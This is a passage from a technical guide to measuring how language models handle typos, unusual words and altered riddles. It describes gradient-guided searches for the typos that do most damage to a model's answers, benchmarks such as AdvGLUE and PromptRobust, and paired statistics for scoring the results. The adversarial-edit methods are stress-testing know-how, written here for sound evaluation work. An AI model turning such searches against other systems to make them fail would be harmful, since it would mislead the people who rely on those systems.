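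But the study had no reworded versions, so it can't fully separate memory of one riddle from a general habit of looking for tricks. Asking "How is this possible?" about an ordinary weekend trip suggests a trick even to someone who has never heard the riddle. A tester could measure that habit by writing riddle-style questions that have no trick and aren't based on a famous riddle.

Careless reading is harder to rule out, because a model may overlook a word precisely because it expects a different one. Jang and colleagues tried to distinguish overlooking a condition from failing to use it. A language model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of reasoning reflected the changed condition. If $p_k$ is 1 when they did and 0 otherwise, and $c_k$ is 1 when the final answer was right, then

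$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\sum_k p_k\, c_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

This is accuracy among only the answers in which the model noticed the condition. The table shows it on 34 altered problems from the AIME mathematics competition for two models, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ 32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5 32B. The figures are approximate and are calculated from the published averages.

| Out of 100 answers | Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ 32B |
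|---|---|---|
| Noticed the condition, right answer | 45 | 40 |
| Noticed the condition, wrong answer | 31 | 42 |
| No sign of noticing, right answer | 1 | 2 |
| No sign of noticing, wrong answer | 23 | 16 |

Careless reading could explain the 16 wrong answers in which QwQ gave no sign of noticing the condition, but it does not easily explain the 42 in which QwQ did. The reasoning model seems to have noticed the condition slightly more often and used it less, but the margins of error on accuracy are about 7 points, so that difference may be due to chance. The problems were also hard, so some of the 42 may be ordinary mathematical mistakes, and testing reworded versions of the problems would show how many.

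*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) sorts the steps in models' solutions to altered puzzles by type of error, separating steps that distort a clue from those that add an assumption or carry an earlier mistake forward. A distorted clue suggests that the model misread the puzzle, while a correct clue followed by the old solution suggests that it recalled the original. GPT-4o's sorting agreed with human annotators' only 71% of the time, so a tester should sort at least the decisive steps by hand.

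### Remembered text and the text in the prompt

In the earlier example of butter in a cup of tea, the expectation of sugar comes from words in the prompt. If "tea" becomes "toast", butter is no longer surprising. In the chameleon puzzle, the expectation of "no" comes from a text in the model's training data. Nothing in the prompt itself favours "no" over "yes", but the prompt only has to resemble that text closely enough for the model to repeat the text's answer.

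Earlier research on surprising words concerned conflicts within the prompt. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, studied what small networks predict after a last word that doesn't fit the sentence so far. One of their illustrations, "Let him easter", is from a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins, who meant it, and another was a typo on the *New York Times* homepage. A network could trust the last word and ignore the rest, or trust the rest and treat the last word as noise. They found that a mixture described the predictions best:

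$$P(x) \propto P_{\text{wider}}(x)^{\lambda}\; P_{\text{last}}(x)^{1-\lambda}$$

Here $P_{\text{wider}}$ is the prediction from the sentence without its last word, and $P_{\text{last}}$ is the prediction from the last word alone. If the wider sentence gives two candidates 80% and 20%, and the last word gives them 10% and 90%, an even mixture ($\lambda = 0.5$) gives 40% and 60%. In English, the best value of $\lambda$ was about 0.5, and the last word alone predicted the networks' behaviour better than the wider sentence alone. In Finnish and Chinese, the wider sentence mattered more.

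Bau and Andreas also replaced random words in the training text, much as BERT's training does. This moved the networks' predictions somewhat closer to those based on the wider sentence. But in the natural languages, the predictions also moved closer to simple word frequencies, so the networks may only have been using context less. The networks were tiny by today's standards, and the English ones learned from just 20,000 sentences, so we can infer little about current models from the values of $\lambda$.

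Even when a prompt isn't based on a famous text, a word in it can mislead much larger models. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) describes a user who wants their car washed and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. The mistake depends partly on training, from which models learn that people walk short distances. But the distance in the prompt triggers it, and a tester can change or delete that phrase.

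Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a similar question 20 times and got no correct answers. When the prompt made the model set out the situation and the task before answering, 85% of its answers were correct. So the model had the information it needed but did not use it in a quick reply. The result comes from a single question, and a widely shared question can soon become a familiar text itself.

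A model can be pulled towards the original answer by text it saw in training or by text in the prompt. To test the prompt's effect alone, a tester can write a new riddle, give the model the riddle and its solution, and then ask an altered version. Since the model did not see the riddle in training, any pull towards the original answer must come from the prompt. For a famous riddle, the tester can compare the model's answers to the altered version with and without the original in the prompt.

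Yan and colleagues ran the second comparison, in which models saw the original problem before the altered one. Scores on the altered problems rose by an average of 5 points in nine models, and by 13 points when the prompt also stated that the wording was correct. Scores should have fallen if exposure to the original were the whole problem. A model that sees both versions can compare them and find the changed word. The prompt presented the original as an example, which may also have hinted that the next problem was different. Most of the errors remained, so having the original to compare was often not enough to stop models from giving the remembered answer.

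## Searching for the most damaging small changes

Testing a model on random typos gives a rough estimate of how often it fails, but can easily miss rare, severe failures. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible single-letter typos, and five turn a right answer into a wrong one. A tester who tries ten random typos has only about a 5% chance of hitting one of the five. But a service that receives a million such questions, each with one random typo, would fail about 5,000 times.

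A worst-case test deliberately looks for those five typos. It can show that a small change breaks the answer and which words are most fragile, but not how often people would make that change by accident.

### How the search works

Trying every typo is practical only for single edits. In a question of 200 letters, a typist could leave out any letter, double it or hit one of about five neighbouring keys instead, which gives roughly 1,400 possible edits. Four edits can be combined in more than 100 billion ways, so a search program takes shortcuts:

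1. Rank the words by their importance to the answer. With access to the model's weights, the program can use gradients to estimate each word's influence. Without them, it can delete each word in turn and see how far the probability of the right answer falls.
2. Try small edits to the most important words.
3. Keep the edit that does the most damage.
4. Repeat from the edited text until it reaches a fixed number of edits.

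The program never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss a harmful pair of typos if neither does much damage alone. "Worst case" therefore means the worst change the search found. A search that finds nothing does not prove the model is robust.

### Keeping the meaning and counting the attempts

The edits must not change how a person understands the item. This matters more in a search than in a random test, because the easiest way to change a model's answer is to change the question. An unrestricted search would soon change "two" to "ten" and count the new answer as a failure.

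For translation, Sperduti and Moreo describe a rule by Michel and others (2019) that weighs the damage against the size of the change:

$$A = s(x, \tilde{x}) + \frac{s(y, y^*) - s(\tilde{y}, y^*)}{s(y, y^*)}$$

Here $s$ is a similarity score from 0 to 1, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the original and edited sentences, $y$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the model's translations of them, and $y^*$ is the correct translation. The edit counts as a successful attack only if $A$ is greater than 1. If the two sentences have a similarity of 0.9 and the translation's score falls by half, from 0.6 to 0.3, $A$ is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. With a similarity of only 0.4, the same fall gives 0.9, and the edit doesn't count. A similarity score can stay high even when a small edit reverses the meaning, such as "can" to "can't", so the tester still needs people to check the edits. It is best to show them only the edited item and ask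 for the answer, because anyone who also sees the original already knows what the damaged words should be.

The tester also has to report the number of edits and the number of attempts. Eight edits alter a ten-word question much more than a 60-word one. The number of attempts matters because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and a program tries 50 edits that make no difference, there is still a 99.5% chance of at least one wrong answer. The tester should therefore rerun each damaging edit several times, and rerun the clean question just as often.

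### Adversarial typos in mathematics problems

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for the most damaging typos in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in two broader benchmarks, BBH and MMLU. Their program used gradients to pick words, then tried replacing letters with neighbouring keys, doubling letters, dropping letters and adding spaces. The prompts told the models to think step by step, and the program did not alter that instruction.

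The program compared edits by measuring how probable each one made the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." This works for any question, even if the program isn't given the right answer. But it is only a substitute for measuring wrong answers, so a search that targeted wrong answers directly might do more damage.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K by number of edits. For the models in the last four rows, Gan and colleagues reused the edits they had found with Mistral 7B.

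| Model | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 15.1% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.3% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 14.7% | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.7% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 39.9% | 38.7% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Vicuna 33B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 62.8% | 57.9% | 53.4% |
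| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 87% | 86% | 84% | 81% |

Gan and colleagues conclude that typos have a negligible effect on a model that understands text about as well as people do. This understates the effect on GPT-4, whose wrong answers rose from 12 to 19 per 100 questions. They tested GPT-4 on only 100 questions from each benchmark. Its smaller loss of accuracy could also mean that typos chosen for Mistral missed GPT-4's weak points.

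All these models date from early 2024 or before. Zhao and colleagues tested newer models in 2025, but with random typos. The average loss from random typos is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss from the same number and kinds of typo. Neither study measured the worst-case loss of a 2026 model. To measure that loss, it is better to run the search on the model itself, because edits found by searching another model may understate the damage.

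### Random and chosen typos on the same problems

Gan and colleagues also made four random edits to each question, using the same kinds of typo. On GSM8K the results were:

| Model | Clean | 4 random edits | 4 chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 39.9% | 40.3% | 29.8% |
| Vicuna 33B | 38.2% | 37.4% | 26.4% |

The chosen typos lowered Gemma's and Vicuna's scores by more than ten points each. A tester with only the random results would have concluded that four typos make almost no difference to either model. Vicuna's drop is striking because the program had chosen its edits for Mistral.

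Both models may do worse because they share a weakness, or because the edits damage the question's meaning. Gan and colleagues report no human check of meaning. They point out that the edited and original questions had a Jaccard coefficient (the share of elements that two texts have in common) above 0.8, but a high overlap doesn't show whether an edit removed something essential. For example, "two" was among the words that the program edited unusually often, and deleting its "w" would turn it into "to".

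One of their MMLU examples asks which of these an objective should not be: broad, achievable, measurable or time-bound. The program's first edit changed "Time-bound" to "Tie-bound". The intended answer is still "broad", but a model that chooses "tie-bound" may have read the word correctly as written.

GPT-4 solved 81% of its sample after eight edits, which suggests that most of the edited questions were still readable. Unreadable questions therefore probably don't explain all of Mistral's 24.5-point loss. This evidence is indirect, since GPT-4 might have filled in the damaged parts of well-known problems from memory.

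### AdvGLUE and the items that people rejected

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did check the meaning. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers five language tasks, including judging film reviews and inference between sentences. They searched for text edits that damaged the performance of BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, and kept only items that made all three answer wrongly with no more than 15% of the words changed. Five people then answered each remaining item, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four gave the original answer.

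The abstract states that around 90% of the generated items changed the meaning or misled people too. The breakdown in the paper supports a weaker claim. From the middle of each range that Wang and colleagues give, 100 generated items would have fared roughly as follows:

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Search finished | 100 |
| After removing items that didn't fool all three models or changed too many words | 30 |
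| After removing items on which people disagreed | 20 |
| After removing items whose answer had changed | 12 |

People rejected about 18 of the 30 items they saw. Nobody checked the other 70 for meaning, so some of them may have been valid. Because people rejected more than half of the items they checked, a benchmark without human review could badly understate a model's robustness.

Typos preserved the meaning better than replacement words did. Before any filtering, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among raters (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.50 for film reviews with typos and 0.20 to 0.24 for reviews in which a program had replaced whole words. Some of the typos, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish", would be odd for a person to make.

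On the final typo items, BERT-large scored 32%, RoBERTa-large 57%, and DeBERTa-large, a later encoder, 75%. These scores don't measure how often typos cause errors, because Wang and colleagues selected items that had already fooled similar models. The success rate of the search is more informative. In one inference task, the typo program caused errors on 69% of the items that the models had answered correctly, and on 9% it did so with a typo that passed every filter. The share of items with a valid, damaging typo is probably between 9% and 69%, because the filters removed invalid items but also valid ones that fooled only one or two models.

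Sperduti and Moreo object that AdvGLUE doesn't specify the number and type of misspellings, so a tester can't relate the drop in performance to the size of the change. AdvGLUE reports how many of its items are typo items (933 of 4,978), but not how many edits each contains. Sperduti and Moreo also note that AdvGLUE, its successor AdvGLUE++ and two other benchmarks all generate misspellings with the same program, TextBugger. Any agreement among the four benchmarks may partly reflect their use of the same program.

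### PromptRobust and edits to the instruction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, edited the instruction instead of the question. A single bad instruction can affect every item that follows it, but each search for one took about 100 passes through a dataset, or about 100,000 answers for a dataset of 1,000 items.

Two programs that made typos reduced scores by an average of 17% and 21% relative to the unaltered prompts, and two that replaced words reduced them by 31% and 33%. But one replacement changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the sum", and a model that then added up the numbers was following the instruction. The limits on typos were also loose. One program could make up to 30 character edits, enough to replace every letter of "Compute the result of".

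Five people compared 100 edited instructions with their originals and judged at least 85% acceptable. They rejected changing "choose between 'positive' and 'negative'" to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'", but accepted changing "mathematical question" to "mathematical answer". The unacceptable edits could still affect the results, because if 15% of the instructions were bad and each cut the score to zero, they alone would cause an average loss of 15%. Zhu and colleagues report that their conclusions held when they left out the unacceptable instructions.

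The average loss was about 33% without worked examples and 21% with three. The examples probably helped because they show what the task is even when the instruction is damaged. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, where the typos were in the questions, extra examples did not narrow the gap.

Losses also ranged from 8% for GPT-4 to 69% for Vicuna 13B. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with instructions found by attacking ChatGPT, and they warn that this may have made GPT-4 look more robust than it is. When Gan and colleagues applied one of the PromptRobust typo programs to the instructions of their own three models, average accuracy fell by only about 0.1 points. Losses from damaged instructions in one set of models therefore poorly predict losses in another.

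### Misread words, changed tokens or disturbed reasoning

A typo chosen to do damage could make a model misread a word, split the text into unfamiliar tokens, or disrupt the reasoning that follows. Gan and colleagues' program chose extra spaces more often than any other type of edit. A second space between two words changes the tokens but leaves every word intact, so any harm it does can't come from a misspelling. However, some of their published examples have a space inside a word, as in "object ve", which damages the word too, so a tester should count these cases separately.

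Two examples suggest that the damage can spread beyond the edited word. In one problem, the program changed "much" to "muxh", and Mistral's attention also moved away from "increased" and "by 150%", which were intact. In another, "year" became "yar" and "has" became "haas". The model then shortened the name Regina to "A" and reversed the relationship between this year's and last year's numbers. Misreading "yar" may explain the reversal, but the shortened name has no obvious connection with either typo. These are single examples, and Mistral gets most GSM8K problems wrong even without typos.

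With four edits, Mistral lost 38% of its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 18% on MMLU. This difference is only weak evidence that typos do more harm when a task requires long chains of reasoning. MMLU has four answer options, so guessing alone scores 25%. Mistral lost about a third of its accuracy above that baseline, close to its loss in mathematics, though a second set of figures in the same paper puts the MMLU loss nearer a quarter. The models also reasoned step by step on both benchmarks.

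After finding a damaging typo, the tester can ask the model to copy out the question with the spelling corrected. A wrong word in the copy points to a misreading. A correct copy doesn't fully rule one out, because the model may handle the typo better when asked to fix spelling than when solving the problem. If the copy is correct, the tester can use the equal-token-count control to check whether an unusual token split is enough to cause the failure. If the model passes that too, the tester can look for the first wrong step in its reasoning and check whether it involves the damaged word.

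## Scoring the tests and reading the results

A paired test scores each question twice, once in its clean version and once in its changed version. The tester has to work out from these scores whether the change hurt the model's performance and, if so, whether reliance on context was the cause.

Suppose a tester has 200 multiple-choice questions about short texts (the numbers are invented). One clean text is "She stirred a spoonful of sugar into her tea", and the question asks what the tea now contains: sugar, fat, salt or alcohol. In the changed version she stirs in butter, so the right answer is fat. The model gets 160 questions right in the clean version and 154 in the changed one.

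| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 146 | 14 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 8 | 32 |

### Loss and flips

Let $n$ be the number of questions, $r$ the number right when clean, $b$ the number lost (right, then wrong) and $c$ the number gained (wrong, then right). Three common measures are

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{6}{200} = 3\text{ points}$$

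$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{b-c}{r} = \frac{6}{160} = 3.75\%$$

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n} = \frac{22}{200} = 11\%$$

The average loss hides changes that cancel out. If 36 answers had gone from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, the loss would still be 3 points, but a third of the answers would have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found this pattern when it compared language models with their compressed copies. Accuracy usually differed by no more than 2%, but 5% or more of the answers could change.

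The relative loss doesn't show how many extra errors users will see. When tested with typos, the largest Gemma model lost a smaller share of its score than the smallest, but about as many answers per hundred questions. The relative loss also doesn't correct for guessing. Random answers would score 25%, and the model in the example started 55 points above that. It lost 3 of those points, or about 5.5%.

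The flip rate does not show the direction of the change, since 8 correct answers lost and 14 gained would also give 11%. It also tends to be low for accurate models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) studied how answers change when the options are reordered, and showed that accuracy limits how many can change. A similar limit applies here because every flip includes one wrong answer. A model that gets 95% right on each version makes ten errors per hundred questions across the two, so its flip rate cannot exceed 10%.

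### Whether the loss could be chance

The exact McNemar test checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. It uses only the 22 flips, because the other 178 questions carry no information about direction. If the change did as much good as harm, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 is

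$$p = 2\sum_{k=14}^{22}\binom{22}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{22} \approx 0.29$$

*MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the test to compare a Yiddish model with Llama and gives the Python function for it. Here the call would be `scipy.stats.binomtest(14, 22, 0.5)`. With 22 flips, p is below 0.05 only if the split is 17 to 5 or more uneven.

A p-value of 0.29 doesn't show that the change was harmless. A confidence interval is more informative, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate one from the differences between paired scores. Let $d_i$ be 1 for a lost question, −1 for a gained one and 0 otherwise, with an average of $\bar d$. The standard error is

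$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

In the example this is about 2.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 7.6. The data are compatible with no harm, but also with a loss more than twice the one observed. Treating the two versions as separate tests would widen the margin from 4.6 to 8 points, because it would ignore that questions that are hard in one version tend to be hard in the other.

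Small tests often produce nonsignificant results with wide confidence intervals. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two models on paired questions and found no significant difference in any of its German tests, but one of the confidence intervals extended 25 points either way.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true average loss of 3 points, at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

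$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(d)}{0.03^2}$$

With the example's variance of about 0.109, the tester would need about 950 questions. Miller's illustration, which assumes a similar variance, gives 969. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions (70 lost and 40 gained), p would be about 0.006.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Four typos in the same sentence are not independent tests, because a model may fail all four if the sentence itself is difficult. Miller recommends standard errors that account for groups of related questions, and found that on one reading-comprehension benchmark they were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

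McNemar's test can also miss a change that disturbs many answers without favouring either direction. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) tested how the software that runs a model affects its answers to 3,380 questions. One setting stored attention's keys and values at lower precision. Compared with one ordinary run, 63 answers changed from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, so p was 0.93. But the setting flipped 3.4% of the marks, about twice as many as Rane saw when the same questions arrived in a different order. A tester should therefore report the flip rate alongside the p-value and compare it with the rate for repeated runs of the same input.

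### Whether the new errors fit the expected word

Suppose that in nine of the 14 lost questions, the model gave the answer that fits the expected word instead of the word written, such as "sugar" for the tea with butter. These substitution errors make up 64% (9/14) of the new errors. A model that chose at random among the three wrong options would average about a third, and would make nine or more substitution errors out of 14 less than 2% of the time.

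So the errors seem to follow the context. The model answered as if the text contained the word the context suggested, and random slips would rarely match that word so often. The other five errors, such as "salt", fit neither word and need a different explanation.

The evidence is strongest for familiar words. For a rare word, the tester must also ask the model about the word alone, because the model may never have learned it. If the new word splits into more tokens than the old one, the tester also needs the equal-token-count control.

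The share doesn't show how many errors there were. If a better model lost only three questions, all to substitution errors, its share would be 100%. With only 14 errors, the share is also imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 87%. The count is worth reporting as a fraction of the questions that the model answered correctly in their clean form, which here is 9 out of 160, or 5.6%. That figure still leaves out any substitution errors among the 32 questions that the model got wrong both times.

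*VisualFLIP* (2026) uses a similar measure for images. It shows a model two versions of a picture that require different answers to the same question. The collapse rate is the share of pairs with at least one right answer in which the model gives the same answer to both versions. In the text example, the model got at least one version right in 168 pairs. If it repeated its answer only in the nine substitution errors, the collapse rate would be 9/168, or 5.4%.

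None of this works for typos such as "suger", where the answer that fits the expected word is the correct one.

### How much answers vary without any change

Some of the 22 flips would probably have happened even if the tester had just run the clean version twice. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models the same multiple-choice questions twice, with the options in the same order. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions, GPT-5.6 Terra on 6.2% and GPT-6 Luna on 16.8%. Reordering the options changed about as many answers for the first two models, and somewhat more for Luna (21.0%). Without the repeat run, a tester could easily have attributed most of these changes to the order of the options.

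Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation. Rane did this with a small Qwen model, and restarting the software still changed 25% of the generated texts, 3.0% of the final answers and 1.4% of the marks. Rounding in the model's arithmetic depends on which other questions the computer processes at the same time. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of a calculation may then go differently. When Rane switched on a mode that makes the arithmetic independent of the other questions, restarting and reordering changed nothing. Testers who run their own models can therefore remove this source of flips.

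A temperature of zero can also exaggerate small effects and hide large ones. Suppose the model answers with a single token and has only two options. If a typo lowers the probability of the right answer from 55% to 45%, the model goes from always right to always wrong. If the typo lowers it from 95% to 60%, the model is still always right. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise and recommends asking each question several times instead.

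Testers can detect smaller differences between models by combining pairing with averages over repeated answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores 50% on a programming benchmark with 164 questions. Another model's score must differ by about 11 points to be significant without pairing, and by 8 points with it. If the tester also averages repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough.

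One repeat run is not enough to estimate the random flip rate. Rane ran the same set-up three times, and the number of flips between two runs ranged from 25 to 62. When the two runs with the fewest flips between them served as the baseline, Rane's procedure rejected the third, even though the set-up was identical. The baseline also differs between systems. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), restarting one model flipped none of its decisions in 16-bit form but 20 in 4-bit form.

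In the worked example, suppose that three clean runs differ from one another on 12, 16 and 20 questions. The average is 16 questions, or 8%, so changing the word has raised the flip rate by only about 3 points, to 11%. Comparing the clean runs shows how many flips to expect from random variation alone. This variation tends to produce similar numbers of losses and gains, so it makes the average loss less precise without shifting it much.

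### Meaningless words around the question

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used repeated answers to look for flips caused by meaningless text. They generated 10,000 strings of three to eight random letters, such as "nwz" and "grfogdm", and removed any that were too common in English. They made ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from these pseudo-words and placed one before each question, as a separate message. The questions came from four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

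Eight models each answered every question 20 times without the extra text and twice with each of the ten texts, which gives 20 answers in each condition. The models used no reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed.

Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly without the extra text, and $s_{ij}$ the probability with text $j$. Zhang and colleagues estimated both from the share of correct answers. The change for a question, averaged over the $M$ texts, is

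$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

Instability is the average size of this change over all $N$ questions, regardless of direction:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the $m$ questions that suffered most, here the worst 10%:

$$\text{worst-tail degradation} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{worst }m} \Delta_i$$

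With only one answer per version, instability is the same as the flip rate, so it would be 11% in the worked example. The worst 10% would be 20 questions, the 14 lost ones and six that didn't change, giving a worst-tail degradation of 70%. That figure is nearly meaningless because the same answers are used both to pick the worst questions and to measure how much they got worse.

Some of this problem remains even with 20 answers per condition. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated how large each measure would be by chance. For every question, they drew random groups from the answers given without extra text and treated some of the groups as if the text had been present. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result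 from the measured value.

The table shows the corrected results for two of the models, in percentage points except for the clean accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Clean accuracy | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
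| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

GPT-5.5's average score on MMLU-Pro barely changed, but its score on the 50 worst-affected questions fell by an average of 10 points. Mistral Large 3's overall score on GPQA fell by only 3 points, but on its 19 worst-affected questions it lost more than half of the available marks. Each model had similar drops on its worst-affected questions in both benchmarks, so most of the difference between the two comes from the models rather than the questions.

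The correction matters more for GPT-5.5 than for Mistral. Chance accounted for 10.6 of GPT-5.5's uncorrected worst-tail degradation of 20.6 on MMLU-Pro, and for 12.1 of Mistral's 65.3 on GPQA. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the drop. The drop was 12.0 for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral, so selection alone does not explain the degradation.

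Different models failed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. When the worst-affected tenth of questions was listed for each model, two models' lists had a Jaccard overlap of 0.09, compared with 0.05 for random lists. In a set of 500 questions, two such lists of 50 would share about eight questions, instead of the five expected by chance. Noise can't explain this disagreement, because each model's own changes were fairly consistent between the two halves of its answers. A tester therefore can't use one model's fragile questions to predict another's.

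GPT-5.4's results tended to change more on questions it had answered inconsistently without the extra text, but the correlation was modest (0.21) and didn't predict whether results would improve or worsen. Rane found a stronger pattern in random flips, 70% of which occurred on the 10% of questions where the model's leading tokens were closest in probability. Repeated clean runs can therefore help a tester find questions worth repeating more times.

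Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, most of the improvement came from the lowest level of reasoning, and going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further.

This study puts odd words outside the question, and none of them affects the right answer. It therefore tests whether strange text disrupts the model's work on a normal question, but doesn't test whether the model interprets a strange word correctly. A language model classified GPT-5.4's new errors on MMLU-Pro, and the results support this distinction. About 62% were calculation errors, and only 6% came from answering a different problem from the one posed.

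The condition closest to a single odd word used only ten tokens, or about three pseudo-words. It still caused some instability, but mostly on different questions from those affected by 10,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.08.

Testers can use the same formulas for words inside the question by replacing the ten texts with ten typos or ten unusual words. They should also look at each change separately, because $\Delta_i$ is an average. If five typos raise the accuracy on a question from 50% to 90% and the other five lower it to 10%, $\Delta_i$ is zero and the question looks stable.

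### Other ways the scores mislead

A small loss may not mean that a model is robust if its clean score is also low, because the model had few correct answers to lose. In the pseudo-word study, GPT-4.1 scored only 3.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the four benchmarks, and its instability there was just 1.0. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a low value may reflect how little room the score had to fall.

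Removing the failed questions creates the opposite problem. If the tester in the worked example keeps only the 160 questions the model got right, the loss becomes 14 out of 160, or 8.75%, partly because the model got some of those 160 right by luck and would miss them in a second clean run. To avoid this, the tester can choose the questions with one clean run and measure the clean score with another. Reporting right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately also helps, as *Are You Sure?* (2023) does for models that change their answers when a user challenges them. In the example, 8.75% of the right answers flipped, compared with 20% of the wrong ones.

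Memorised benchmarks can make a model look more or less robust than it is. The model may recall the answer despite a damaged word, or it may depend so closely on the original wording that any change lowers its score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of contamination in 13.8% of a sample of MMLU questions. It also found that replacing direct references in some questions with indirect ones lowered accuracy by 7 points on average and by nearly 20 in law and ethics. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased MMLU questions than on the originals.

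A tester can check whether a model depends on the exact wording of the questions by rephrasing each one in ordinary words. Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) do this automatically in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*. If rephrasing lowers accuracy as much as the unusual word does, the unusual word is probably not the problem. If the model is recalling benchmark answers despite the unusual word, its accuracy will fall much less on the published benchmark than on newly written questions of similar difficulty.

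A change of meaning shows up when people who see only the changed version disagree with the answer key. Suppose they disagree with the key on five of the 14 lost questions and on no others. Removing those five leaves nine losses and eight gains among 195 questions, and the average loss shrinks from 3 points to 0.5. The reviewers should check all the questions, or at least a random sample, because checking only the losses would remove bad questions that count against the model and leave in those that count in its favour.

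Automatic graders may make the same mistake that the test is meant to detect. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave language models an altered answer key to mark answers against. The models often ignored the key when it conflicted with their prior knowledge, and common changes to the prompt didn't fix this. In a test of unusual words, the right answer is often surprising too. A grader that reads "butter" as "sugar" could mark the substitution error "it contains sugar" as correct, and the tested model would seem to have read the word correctly.

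This problem shows up when the grader's marks disagree with human marks mainly on the changed versions, or when the share of substitution errors is suspiciously close to zero. Before using a grader, the tester can give it prepared answers, half correct and half substitution errors, and count how many of each it marks wrongly. For multiple-choice questions, it is safer to have a program compare the chosen letter with the key, because that comparison doesn't depend on which words are likely in the context.

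## Choosing a remedy and checking its side effects

If tests show that a model misreads words, a team can change the prompt, correct the text before the model reads it, supply definitions, retrain the model or switch to one that reads text letter by letter. A remedy that makes the model correct typos more readily may also make it overwrite rare words that the writer intended.

In the earlier drug example, the model should keep "hydralazine" if its probability in context is above about 0.1%. If a remedy makes the model act as if people mistakenly wrote "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine" ten times as often as they do, that threshold rises to about 1%. At a context probability of 0.5%, the model would then replace "hydralazine", even though the odds are 5 to 1 that the writer meant it.

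Other remedies give the model better evidence, such as a definition or direct access to the letters. These could help with both typos and unusual words.

### Prompts that say what to do with odd words

An instruction is the remedy that takes the least compute, since it needs no training and adds only a few dozen tokens to each request. *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) includes one for a task where the model judges a sentence against a premise. The instruction is to correct misspelled words but generally to leave wrong numbers alone.

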